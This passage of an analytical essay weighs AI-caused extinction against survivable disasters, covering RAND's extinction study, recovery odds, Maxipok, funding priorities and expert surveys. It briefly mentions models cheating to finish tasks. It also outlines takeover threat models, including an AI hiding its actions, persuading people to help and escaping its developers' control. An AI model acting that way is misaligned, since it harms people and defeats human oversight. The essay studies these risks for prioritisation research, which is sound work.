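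Nicoll observes that Kahn's charts of past wars include a line for unexpected gaps in how military forces operated, but his charts of future wars leave it out. Planners had always overlooked some effects of new weapons and would presumably keep doing so. The observation also applies to anyone planning for AI disasters.

### How hard extinction would be to bring about

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes a 2025 RAND study he led on whether AI could cause human extinction. He and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

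They then tried to disprove their own view by asking whether an AI with the goal of killing everyone could succeed by exploiting nuclear war, disease or climate change. They did not count a collapse of civilization as success. They also did not estimate how likely an AI was to try, because they doubted that such forecasts were much use to policymakers.

- **Nuclear war.** They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive and could rebuild the population.
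- **Disease.** They could not rule extinction out. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. An AI would therefore also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.
- **Climate change.** Ordinary warming would leave some places habitable. Deliberate heating on a far more extreme scale might not, and the team accepted this as a real extinction threat, although it was unclear what part AI would play in it.

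According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025) quotes the report's conclusion that extinction by any of the three routes would not be plausible unless somebody intended it, and would be hard to achieve even then.

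The study is good evidence that a very deadly disaster would usually leave survivors, but weaker evidence that an AI would have to want extinction to cause it. The deaths that Soares and Greenblatt fear most would be by-products of an AI's industrial growth. An AI's factories could overheat the Earth without the AI having any view about whether humans should exist. The study's conclusion about intent covers only the scenarios that the team examined.

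*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply by the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, objects that an AI would not have to kill everyone at the start. It points out that conquerors rarely kill everybody in the country they want. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed some 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could kill the rest of humanity later, by any means and over any length of time.

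This is a strong objection to treating a low initial death toll as reassuring. The Dutch got their country back after five years because Allied armies came from outside, but after a worldwide takeover there would be no outside force to help. However, the objection doesn't show that gaining control would be easy, and an AI would probably need most of Vermeer's four capabilities to keep control.

Vermeer advises against halting AI development as a precaution, because people care about the benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research, which would also reduce smaller and more certain harms. These measures make sense on almost any view of the risk. But his advice against a halt does not follow from the study's findings, because it depends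 on how likely a catastrophe is and how much people would lose from a halt, and the study did not estimate either.

### How many survivable disasters equal one extinction

If extinction is hard to cause, a larger share of AI disasters will leave survivors. Whether premise 3 holds for these disasters depends on how likely they are and how much of the long-term future each would destroy.

Let *r* be the chance that humanity recovers from a disaster, and let *q* be the share of the future's value that a recovered civilization keeps. If extinction would destroy all of the future's value, a survivable disaster destroys 1 − *rq* of it in expectation. The survivable disaster therefore matters as much as extinction for the long term if it is 1/(1 − *rq*) times as likely.

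The disaster has to be 20 times as likely as extinction if *rq* is 0.95, but only 5 times as likely if *rq* is 0.8. These values and the ones in the table are illustrative.

| Imagined disaster | *r* | *q* | Expected loss, compared with extinction | How many times as likely it must be to matter as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-designed disease kills one person in ten, and institutions keep working | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2% | About 50 |
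| A war that AI systems helped to start kills most people, but any recovery is complete | 0.95 | 1 | 5% | 20 |
| Humanity is certain to recover, but as a harsher civilization | 1 | 0.8 | 20% | 5 |
| An AI takes over, spares most people and never gives up control | 0 | Any | 100% | 1 |

The takeover in the last row kills fewer people than the war but counts as much as extinction, because nobody recovers from it.

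Small differences in *rq* can change which risk has the larger expected loss. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of a disaster that humanity could survive. If *rq* is 0.95, the survivable disaster has an expected loss of 0.5 percent of the future, half as much as extinction. If *rq* is 0.8, the expected loss is 2 percent, twice as much as extinction. Someone who says humanity would "almost certainly" recover could mean 0.95 or 0.99. To match the expected loss from extinction, the survivable disaster would have to be 20 times as likely as extinction at the first figure and 100 times as likely at the second.

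The formula can also support putting extinction first. Krueger thinks it could be more likely than not that AI will completely disempower humanity and drive it extinct. If the chance of extinction is above 50 percent, a disaster that humanity recovers from cannot be as likely, let alone 20 times as likely. Krueger's ranking would then be right on long-term grounds, and the disagreement would be about how likely extinction is.

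The assumption that extinction would destroy all of the future's value is also questionable. By MacAskill's estimates, extinction might destroy only a quarter of it, because other civilizations could take humanity's place. A disaster from which humanity was certain to recover, but which reduced the future's value by 5 percent, would then need to be only five times as likely as extinction to matter as much.

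### What history shows about recovery

Most people who have studied *r* think it is high. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a disaster catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, and they generally expect humanity to recover from such disasters. The Black Death killed a third of Europe, and the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 50 to 100 million people, but neither ended civilization anywhere. Citing 2020 research by Luisa Rodriguez, Grey and Segerie describe a collapse that humanity never recovers from as possible but extremely improbable.

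RAND's economists had reached a similar view about nuclear war. In *Economic Recovery*, Hirshleifer (1965) expected a period of hardship after an attack but found nothing in the historical record to justify pessimism about eventual recovery.

Ord argues in *The Precipice* that even a complete collapse of civilization would probably be temporary. Civilization arose independently several times, so it did not depend on a single stroke of luck. Survivors would also have advantages that the first farmers lacked, including domesticated crops and ruined cities full of refined metal. MacAskill is also broadly optimistic in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), but he worries about fossil fuels. The first industrial societies burned coal that was easy to reach, and if people use up most of what remains, a second industrial revolution could be much harder.

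None of the historical cases closely resembles a worldwide collapse. The Soviet Union rebuilt while other industrial economies were still working, and the Black Death left fields, roads and buildings intact. People have never had to rebuild an industrial economy without outside help.

Organization might be the hardest part of recovery. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, explains that industrial society depends on the division of labor, which depends on government. People are reluctant to go to work if looters might empty their homes, and they need a reliable form of payment. If highways become unsafe, distant towns stop trading. A country could therefore have enough workers and machines to recover but be unable to organize them.

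AI could make it harder to recover from a disaster. If AI systems ran power grids, hospitals and supply chains, survivors who shut them down might find that nobody knew how to do the work without them. Continuing to use them might be dangerous if one of them had caused the disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the institutions that keep AI under control may be the same ones people would need for recovery, so a disaster could destroy both protections at once.

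All this makes a high value of *r* reasonable for disasters that no hostile AI survives, but it doesn't give a precise figure. It is of little use for disasters that leave AI systems in control, because evidence about how people rebuild after a war doesn't help estimate whether they could defeat an AI that had already beaten them.

Even less is known about *q*. A slow recovery would matter little in itself. If humanity could last Sagan's 10 million years, a 10,000-year recovery would take only 0.1 percent of that time. It would also leave humanity exposed to natural disasters for longer. At Ord's estimate of one in 10,000 per century, the chance of natural extinction during those 10,000 years is about 1 percent, although a small population would be more vulnerable.

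The quality of the civilization that followed could matter far more. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a recovered civilization need not have today's institutions or technology to have a good future. It might have better ones. But generations of fighting over food could also leave people with crueler laws and less concern for strangers, and AI might then let them lock those values in. Nobody can observe what such a civilization would do over the next million years, so even a confident estimate of *r* leaves *rq* very uncertain.

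### How one disaster changes the risk of the next

Even if a disaster left enough people for humanity to recover, the survivors could face a high risk of extinction. According to the RAND report, a much smaller population would be less able to withstand natural catastrophes.

The survivors' descendants would also have to deal with AI again. A disaster before anyone had built advanced AI would mostly postpone the problem. If people recovered from a failed takeover, they would know more about the danger than anyone does today. But they might also inherit working chips and copies of dangerous models, and build dangerous AI again long before their governments were strong enough to manage it.

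For example, suppose *rq* is 0.95 before counting any effect on later risks, and humanity's chance of surviving all later dangers is 80 percent without the disaster but 72 percent after recovering from it. The recovered civilization's expected value is then a tenth lower, and the loss from the disaster rises from 5 to 14.5 percent of the future's value. The disaster would matter as much as extinction if it were about 7 times as likely, rather than 20 times.

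An AI disaster that humanity survived could reduce the risk of extinction, because people can learn from disasters and near-disasters. In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Within a year, they had set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow and signed a treaty that banned most nuclear tests. An AI disaster that killed a million people might similarly persuade governments to agree on controls they had rejected.

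Shocks don't reliably produce safeguards. In his 1960 article, Kahn expected that a humiliating loss of Berlin would lead the United States to double its defense budget and lead its allies to mobilize. After an AI disaster, governments might ban the most dangerous systems or race to build stronger ones for protection.

In the same example, if the disaster raised the chance of surviving later dangers from 80 to 84 percent, the loss would fall to 0.25 percent of the future's value. The disaster would then have to be 400 times as likely as extinction to matter as much. If the chance rose above about 84.2 percent, the disaster would be a net benefit for the long term under the formula. That would still be no reason to let it happen, because the formula leaves out the people the disaster kills, and governments can adopt the same safeguards without a disaster, as they did after the Cuban missile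 crisis.

### What present lives alone can justify

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, of the kind that agencies apply to road safety, justifies spending far more on prevention, even without estimates of the long-term future. They think the longtermist argument is unsuitable for a democracy, since it could require living people to accept extreme sacrifices for small reductions in existential risk. Voters could accept a policy based on the value of their own lives, and Shulman and Thornley expect it to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy would.

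An example with round numbers shows why the sums can be so large. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. Suppose a $400 billion program reduced every American's chance of dying in a catastrophe over the next decade by 0.1 percentage points. It would save 340,000 lives in expectation in a population of 340 million. Those lives would be valued at $3.4 trillion, more than eight times the program's cost. The program would break even if it reduced each person's risk by about 0.012 percentage points.

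The weak point, as in Bostrom's calculation about future lives, is that someone has to assume how much a program would reduce the risk. Even a large program is worthless if it achieves nothing, and governments can't easily check whether they have lowered the chance of something that has never happened. But the stakes in a survivable disaster are finite and familiar, so a tiny, speculative reduction in risk cannot justify an unlimited budget.

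Like the equivalence view, this argument gives extinction almost no special status. A disaster that kills one person in ten matters as much as extinction when it is ten times as likely. Anyone who accepts the argument has a strong reason to spend money to prevent AI disasters, including ones that humanity would certainly survive.

Cost-benefit analysis gives less support to measures that would mainly help humanity recover. A $1 billion refuge for 10,000 people, with a one in 1,000 chance of being the only thing that keeps them alive in a catastrophe, would save ten lives in expectation. Those lives are valued at $100 million, a tenth of the refuge's cost. Yet RAND estimates that a few thousand people might be enough to revive the species. Shulman and Thornley would let governments also count what citizens are willing to pay for humanity's future, beyond what they would pay to protect themselves.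 The refuge would pass if that added at least $900 million, which is less than $3 per American.

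## Whether preventing existential catastrophe is enough

A permanent dictatorship, or an AI takeover that spared everyone, could destroy nearly as much of the future's value as extinction would. This makes premise 4, that a unit of effort does the most good when aimed at preventing extinction, hard to defend as it stands. The obvious fix is to replace "extinction" with "existential catastrophe". Someone who makes this change can accept most of the objections to premises 2 and 3 and still hold that avoiding existential catastrophes is all that matters for the long term.

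### Bostrom's rule

Maxipok, the best-known version of the repaired premise, is Bostrom's rule that people acting for the impartial good should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In an earlier paper, "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he wrote that for utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare and are neutral about risk, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

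An OK outcome need not be a very good one. A civilization that achieves everything it could and one that achieves 60 percent of that both count as OK, so someone following the rule has no reason to prefer the first.

Bostrom called Maxipok a rule of thumb at best. In a 2013 reply to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk*, he wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if the likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. He accepted that the concept is less useful if many equally plausible futures lie in between.

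### How an action can improve the future

MacAskill and Assadi compare any action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which someone simply wastes the time or money. The gain in expected value from taking the action is

(*P*<sub>x</sub> − *P*<sub>b</sub>) × *K*<sub>b</sub> + *P*<sub>x</sub> × (*K*<sub>x</sub> − *K*<sub>b</sub>)

- *P*<sub>x</sub> is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone takes the action.
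- *P*<sub>b</sub> is the chance of avoiding it at the baseline.
- *K*<sub>x</sub> is the expected value of the future if someone takes the action and no catastrophe happens.
- *K*<sub>b</sub> is the expected value of the future at the baseline if no catastrophe happens.

The first part of the sum is the good an action does by making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the good it does by improving futures without a catastrophe. The formula sets the value of a catastrophe at zero.

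Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and can then expect a future half as good as the best one possible. Raising the chance by one percentage point gains 0.5 percent of the best possible value. Raising the quality of the surviving futures by one percentage point gains 0.8 percent. If both improvements took the same effort, someone who looked only at existential risk would miss the better opportunity.

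Following Maxipok could even do harm. MacAskill and Assadi imagine that small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, reducing the value of civilization at all later times by 5 percent. If survival without the world government has a value of 1, expected value is 0.99 without it and 0.95 with it. Someone following Maxipok would still choose the world government, because a 5 percent loss of the future's value is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

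The numbers are invented, and the example works only if the danger soon passes. If terrorists had the same 1 percent chance of success in every century, humanity without a world government would have about a 6 percent chance of extinction within six centuries, so accepting a certain loss of 5 percent would be the better choice. Someone who rejects the world government needs a version of the time of perils hypothesis, or another way to stop the terrorists later.

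### Whether futures fall into two groups

Maxipok would be right in nearly every case if *K* hardly varied. MacAskill and Assadi call the assumption that would guarantee this "Dichotomy". Under Dichotomy, the future will almost certainly have either close to zero value or some very high value, whatever people do. If people can also shift the odds between these two groups of futures, and futures within each group differ very little in value, then almost all the good anyone can do for the long term comes from raising *P*.

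Some people who work on AI think roughly this way. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), MacAskill urges effective altruists to work on a wider range of problems than AI safety and engineered diseases. AGI is AI that can do almost any cognitive task as well as a human expert. One commenter replied that superintelligence would take control of the future from humans, whether the outcome was good or bad. The commenter thought the future was unlikely to lose between 10 and 99.99 percent of its value, then lowered the upper figure to 90 percent after a discussion with someone else.

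The assumption looks implausible at first, because a dictator who ruled the world forever could make the future wonderful, dreadful or anything in between, depending on what the dictator wanted. MacAskill and Assadi nevertheless consider three ways to defend it.

#### Moral convergence

Bostrom suggested in his reply to Beckstead that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best possible course over time. A civilization good enough to achieve 1 percent of the possible value would later achieve, say, 90 percent. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or doesn't, and never leaves it suspended halfway.

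Their main objection is that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. Even if learning what is good would make anyone care about it, a dictator happy with their present goals could refuse to listen to moral arguments. Free societies could also miss the best course by getting morality wrong, putting their own interests first or being unable to undo earlier decisions.

An economic argument gives convergence more support. The more people spend on themselves, the less they gain from each extra dollar, but the gain from spending on moral causes may hardly fall. Suppose someone gets ln(*x*) units of satisfaction from spending *x* dollars on themselves and a millionth of a unit from every dollar they give to a good cause. They will keep $1 million and give away the rest, so with a trillion dollars they would give away 99.9999 percent, even though they care very little about doing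 good. If future people are that rich, most of the universe's resources might go to moral causes.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish wants have no natural end, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to collect as many galaxies as possible. Competition can have the same effect, since if everyone wants to be the richest, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. A more serious problem is that moral spending does good only if people's moral beliefs are right, and people with mistaken beliefs might spend all their money on temples, for example.

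A defender could say that people who want to do whatever is right will come to agree as they share evidence and arguments. But many people care about particular causes instead. If one person simply cares about chickens and another about cows, they may never agree, whatever they learn. Convergence therefore depends on which kind of person ends up with the resources, which people today might influence.

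#### An upper limit on value

Dichotomy could also be true if a nearly perfect future is easy to achieve. MacAskill and Assadi say they would not trade a guaranteed happy civilization of 100 billion people for a 99.9 percent risk of painless extinction and a 0.1 percent chance of something better. If value has an upper limit not far above the value of such a civilization, most civilizations that survive might get close to that limit.

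An upper limit would also solve a problem with expected value reasoning. Without one, a big enough prize can justify any sacrifice for a tiny chance of winning it.

However, the limit has to fall within a narrow range. It must be low enough for most surviving civilizations to get near it, but far enough above the present world for the future to be worth great sacrifices. This is awkward for defenders of the extinction-centered agenda, because lowering the limit makes Maxipok more plausible but also makes the future lost to extinction less important.

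An upper limit on total value also makes the value of an action depend on distant events that seem irrelevant. If total value is already close to the limit because billions of alien civilizations are flourishing, saving humanity adds little. Whether people should prevent an AI takeover would then depend partly on how happy the aliens are, or how happy the ancient Egyptians were. And if the universe contains a lot of life, humanity can affect only a tiny stretch of the curve that relates welfare to value. A short stretch of any smooth curve is almost straight, so people who believed in the limit should act much as though value had no limit.

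Finally, the badness of suffering seems to have no such limit, so the bad futures need not cluster near zero.

#### The best uses of resources

Even without convergence or an upper limit, futures might still fall into two groups if the best use of resources is vastly better than almost any other. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical best use "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be whatever kind of computer produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilization that filled the galaxy with it would have an enormously good future, and almost any other future would be worth almost nothing by comparison. They make the claim precise by requiring other worthwhile uses to average less than a thousandth of the value of near-best uses.

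Whether preventing existential catastrophe is enough depends on how good the best use of matter is compared with the uses people are likely to choose. It doesn't follow that prevention falls short just because nearly every way of arranging matter is worthless. Nearly every arrangement also fails to make a car, but factories still make cars because people choose the arrangement.

The evidence on this is thin and mostly about human pleasure. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. Taken literally, if five seconds were worth ten years, each would be worth over 60 million seconds of ordinary life. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second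 most intense. A factor of two is far short of a thousand, though ten successive doublings would exceed it.

On the other side, people's perception of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings behave similarly. This would make extreme pleasures rarer. But the rule might hold only within each kind of experience. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, even if either is many times better than eating ice cream.

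MacAskill and Assadi also propose a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best experience possible, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Preferring the ten years implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as your own best moments. But people may be unable to imagine an experience that good. Humans evolved under stronger pressure to feel terrible pain than great joy, because an animal can lose its life in minutes but can gain nothing comparable in that time. Other minds might be capable of joys as intense as our worst pains.

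MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right. But even if the claim is true, it does little to support putting extinction first. A free and comfortable civilization that never produced valorium would belong to the nearly worthless group, so its survival would count as an existential catastrophe. Following Maxipok would then mean trying to influence what future people value at least as much as trying to keep them alive.

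### Futures in between

Several groups with different values might divide the universe's resources. If people who produce valorium controlled 30 percent of the star systems and everyone else wasted theirs, the future would have 30 percent of its possible value. Raising their share to 31 percent would add another 1 percent of that possible value without preventing any catastrophe. A single person might also divide their resources between good causes and selfish ones.

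If thousands of independent groups settled space, their differences might average out, so that nearly every future in which humanity survived was about equally good. Possible futures would then fall roughly into two groups, depending on whether humanity survived. But even a predictable average could be influenced, because all the settlers would come from one civilization. If that civilization became more tolerant or more cruel before they left, the average could change too.

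Uncertainty about Dichotomy also makes futures of intermediate value more probable. Someone who gives Dichotomy a 50 percent chance, and otherwise thinks that any value from zero to the maximum is equally likely, must give at least a 40 percent chance to futures with between 10 and 90 percent of the maximum value.

A defender can answer that the stakes may be much higher if Dichotomy is true, so people should act as if it is. MacAskill and Assadi point out that philosophers disagree about how to compare stakes between moral theories, or whether anyone can. There is also a problem with giving theories extra weight because of their stakes. A theory on which the best uses are 100,000 times better would get more extra weight than one on which they are a thousand times better, and a theory on which they are 10 billion times better would get more still. Unless people's confidence falls as fast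 as the stakes rise, the most extreme theory they can think of will settle every decision.

These arguments are strong enough to reject Dichotomy as a safe assumption. They show that *K* can vary a great deal, but not how much anyone today can change it or how many resources that would take.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Defenders of Maxipok can appeal to Bostrom's first caveat, that it is a rule of thumb. "Save for retirement" is good advice, even though it is wrong for someone with a month to live. A rule of thumb is neither true nor false, so a counterexample like the world government cannot refute it. The proper test is whether people who follow it do better than they would by following another rule.

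MacAskill and Assadi test a stricter and more exact claim than Bostrom made. In their version, whenever the long-term stakes are highest, an action that is close to the best overall must also be nearly as close to the best at reducing existential risk. For instance, any action that does 90 percent of the most good possible might have to achieve at least 88 percent of the most that anyone could achieve by reducing existential risk.

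Maxipok can also rest on a weaker assumption than Dichotomy, namely that most lasting departures from humanity's best course would lose more than 90 percent of the future's value. Such departures would themselves be existential catastrophes, so people who followed Maxipok would already be working to prevent them. A permanent dictatorship under a sadist would plausibly lose that much value, but a somewhat unfair division of the galaxy is less likely to.

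Maxipok also has a practical advantage. The governments of the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that could end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values should shape it forever.

In place of Maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi propose that people work on "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. Their examples include the rights of digital beings and the governance of space. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a short summary of their paper, stresses that the proposal does not make reducing existential risk any less valuable in absolute terms.

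Nobody has shown that people would do more good by following this rule. It requires judgments about which institutions and values will turn out best over millions of years, and people tend to favor their own. Existential risk is also hard to judge, although there is at least wide agreement on what to avoid. A reader of Forethought's summary complained that Maxipok assumes people know how to reduce the risk, when they can't agree whether to slow AI down or to press on so that careful developers get there first.

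So Maxipok may be a sensible rule of thumb, but that is not enough to support premise 4. A funder choosing between a laboratory that detects engineered diseases and a campaign for a space treaty would still have to compare the two, because if the rule has exceptions, the funder cannot use it to decide whether this choice is one of them.

### Whether survival keeps other options open

Extinction ends all later choices, whereas people who survive can still rewrite a bad constitution or change their minds about right and wrong. This suggests securing survival now and leaving the rest to descendants who will know more. In the formula, *K*<sub>b</sub> may already be high because later generations will improve the future anyway, so efforts to raise it could wait.

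This is a good argument about mistakes that people can correct. For example, nobody today needs to work out the best tax system for the year 3000. But some decisions could close off most of the alternatives without killing anyone. MacAskill and Assadi's examples include creating a permanent world government, setting the legal rights of digital beings and deciding who owns other star systems. They think all of these could come soon after AGI. If such arrangements last, our descendants may be unable to change them, even if they know better.

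Anyone who wants to preserve options therefore has reason to delay these decisions as well as to prevent extinction. Governments could write major treaties that lapse unless later governments renew them, and could temporarily ban claims on resources in space. These measures would do little to prevent extinction, but they would leave more decisions to later generations.

*Beyond Maxipok*, an online post, similarly argues that avoiding existential risk is necessary for a very good future but not sufficient, since a great outcome would almost certainly also require a good process of reflection about what future to aim for. It recommends putting the world in a position to begin such a process, but not committing to a particular version yet, because nobody understands what a good one requires.

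Some ways of improving the odds of survival, such as the world government in the example, would leave humanity with fewer options later. MacAskill also worries that people who are very afraid of AI takeover might support centralizing AI development so heavily that a human group could seize power more easily.

Slowing down AI development could help with both survival and reflection, but people disagree about how long a delay would have to be. In the comments on *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill argued that the first months of delay matter most. He thinks that stretching the period of fastest progress from six months to a year would do at least as much good as stretching it from one decade to two. Wei Dai replied that a nearly ideal future may require solving several problems, all of them correctly. Suppose there are four, each with a 50 percent chance of going wrong, and each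 decade of delay halves that chance. The chance of solving all four rises from about 6 percent with no delay to 32 percent after ten years and 59 percent after twenty, so the second decade helps slightly more than the first.

If Dai is right, a short pause followed by survival would leave most of the work undone, and people might not have time to fix everything else after the transition to advanced AI.

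### Whether high risk means survival first

A more urgent argument for Maxipok is that if AI will probably take over, nothing else matters much until people have prevented it. One participant in an online discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* objected that problems such as digital rights and space law arise only if humans still control superintelligent AI, and thought such control very unlikely. Another, finm, agreed that anyone who considers takeover overwhelmingly likely should focus strongly on preventing it. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill concedes that his main arguments might seem very weak to someone who holds that view.

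One reader thought he had conceded too much. If there is a 90 percent chance of AI takeover, and a 90 percent chance that humanity would squander the future even without a takeover, the chance of a nearly ideal future is only 1 percent. Eliminating either risk raises that chance to 10 percent, but halving both raises it to 30.25 percent.

MacAskill replied with an example that favors work on survival more. Suppose the risk of takeover is 90 percent, and other problems would halve the value of any future without a takeover. The future has an expected value of 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percent of the maximum. Eliminating the risk of takeover raises this to 50 percent, while halving both problems raises it only to 0.55 × 0.75, or about 41 percent. He still favored working on both, because halving two problems is probably easier than eliminating one.

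The table gives the expected value of the future in both cases, and in a third where the risk of takeover is only 10 percent. That is the top of the 1 to 10 percent range MacAskill has given for existential risk from AI.

| What people achieve | 90% takeover risk, 90% other loss | 90% takeover risk, 50% other loss | 10% takeover risk, 50% other loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 5% | 45% |
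| Halve the takeover risk | 5.5% | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Halve the other loss | 5.5% | 7.5% | 67.5% |
| Halve both | 30.25% | 41.25% | 71.25% |
| Eliminate the takeover risk | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Eliminate the other loss | 10% | 10% | 90% |

In MacAskill's case, halving the takeover risk gains 22.5 percentage points, while halving the other loss gains only 2.5. Someone who believed these numbers would be right to start with takeover. But after that, halving the takeover risk again would gain 11.25 points, while halving the other loss would gain 13.75. If each halving took the same effort, the other loss should come next. High risk therefore supports putting survival first for a while, but is a poor reason to work on nothing else.

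At a 10 percent risk of takeover, the order reverses from the start, and halving the other loss gains nine times as much as halving the takeover risk. Two people could agree on every philosophical question and still recommend opposite priorities because they disagree about how likely an AI takeover is.

These sums treat a future under AI control as worthless. MacAskill notes that people might also be able to affect how well things go after a takeover, perhaps with some of the same measures that would improve a future under human control. If the risk of takeover is 90 percent, improving the futures after a takeover by one percentage point would gain 0.9 points, while reducing the risk by one point would gain at most 0.5. But nobody knows how to shape the values of an AI system that has already escaped its developers' control, and anyone who did might be able to prevent the takeover instead.

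The calculations also treat the two problems as separate. The reader who proposed the first case pointed out that preventing takeover would deserve nearly all the effort if an AI that stayed under control would solve humanity's other problems. MacAskill doubts that it would, and expects people to waste much of the future even if AI systems do what people want. For example, an obedient AI could explain to a dictator why torturing prisoners is wrong and still guard the prison for him.

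## How effort is divided among AI risks

Even if an AI takeover is the worst thing likely to happen this century, the next grant might do more good if spent on another problem. The good a grant does depends on the size of the loss, how much the grant lowers its probability, and what other people are already doing. Earlier teams have usually taken the best opportunities, so the hundredth research team to work on a problem tends to achieve less than the first.

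In a simple model, each doubling of spending on a risk removes the same fraction *k* of it. If the risk has probability *p*, would destroy a share *L* of the future's value, and already receives *S* dollars a year, the value of the next dollar is proportional to *pLk*/*S*.

Suppose an AI takeover has a 10 percent chance of happening and would destroy all the value of the future, while a permanent human dictatorship has a 5 percent chance and would destroy half of it. The expected loss from takeover is four times as large. But if preventing takeover gets ten times as much money, the next dollar does 2.5 times as much good against dictatorship. If it gets a hundred times as much, the next dollar does 25 times as much good against dictatorship. Dictatorship might also be harder to prevent. If *k* were a tenth as large for dictatorship, the next dollar would do four times as much good against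 takeover at a funding ratio of ten to one, but 2.5 times as much good against dictatorship at a hundred to one.

MacAskill's rough guess about the real ratio covers the same range. In a comment on Hutchinson's post, he estimated that effective altruists and the AI safety community put 10 to 100 times as much money and labor, adjusted for quality, into AI safety as into preventing extreme concentrations of power. His estimate leaves out everyone else, including the courts, journalists and opposition parties that spend much of their time stopping people from grabbing power, though few of them are preparing for armies of machines.

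### What people in the field want more of

Many people who lead work on existential risk also think the balance is wrong. In February 2026, organizers surveyed people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. Of those surveyed, 59 agreed to make their answers public.

The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25 percent. Because the question combined the two outcomes, this figure doesn't show how likely respondents thought extinction alone was. One respondent put extinction below 10 percent but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad.

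Respondents also rated whether each area should get more or fewer resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, scored highest at +0.78, and 73 percent wanted more work on it. Making the future better in other ways scored +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its builders didn't intend, scored −0.14. Respondents who saw at least a 50 percent chance that AI would be able to do nearly all jobs by 2032 leaned toward more work on misaligned AI takeover. The slight overall preference for less came almost entirely from those who expected AI to take longer to reach that point.

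Some reasons concerned who else would do the work. One respondent expected national security agencies to deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism, and thought the same agencies were a likely source of authoritarian rule. Someone who believes this should put more effort into preventing tyranny, even if they think bioterrorism is the bigger danger.

Critics objected to the organizers presenting the results as the views of leaders in the field. One complained of an echo chamber, because the organizers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, promoted memos that argued for more work on human takeovers, and then polled the same people. The critic guessed that the group represented about 30 percent of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. An organizer replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the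 poll before reading the memos.

The question was also ambiguous about whether the total budget could grow. Some respondents may have assumed it could and asked for more of everything, while others may have assumed it was fixed and asked for less in some areas to fund others. The −0.14 is therefore compatible with respondents thinking that misaligned AI is the greatest danger but already has most of the available money.

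MacAskill ran a separate survey at the summit, which 16 people answered. He asked them to imagine assigning a highly capable person who could work productively on anything. Their combined ranking was:

1. AI-enabled concentration of human power
2. Misaligned, power-seeking AI
3. AI's effects on knowledge, coordination and decision-making, tied with governance after AGI
5. Biological risks
6. The character of AI systems
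7. The welfare and rights of AI systems
8. Acausal trade, meaning bargains between agents who never communicate
9. Space governance

MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative. Both surveys drew on the same event, so the ranking adds little independent support. It also gives no support to space governance, one of MacAskill and Assadi's own "grand challenges", which came last.

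### Why longtermists moved away from extinction

Hutchinson wanted to know whether longtermists had good reasons for this shift or were following a fashion. Some reasons that came up in conversations with others in the field were about evidence.

Alignment looks easier than many expected. Ten years ago, it seemed possible that AI systems would not understand human goals at all. Now they can usually work out what someone wants from a short, vague request, and when they misbehave, the reason is often understandable, as when a model cheats to finish a task. More people also work on alignment than before, so each additional person may contribute less.

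Moderately fast AI progress could give a few ambitious people time to plan how to exploit the technology while leaving governments too little time to stop them. If AI became superintelligent within days, nobody would have time to plan, and if it took many decades, governments could adapt. Hutchinson also wrote that the US federal government had become less respectful of the separation of powers and unusually hostile to safety laws, which could let AI executives gain more power.

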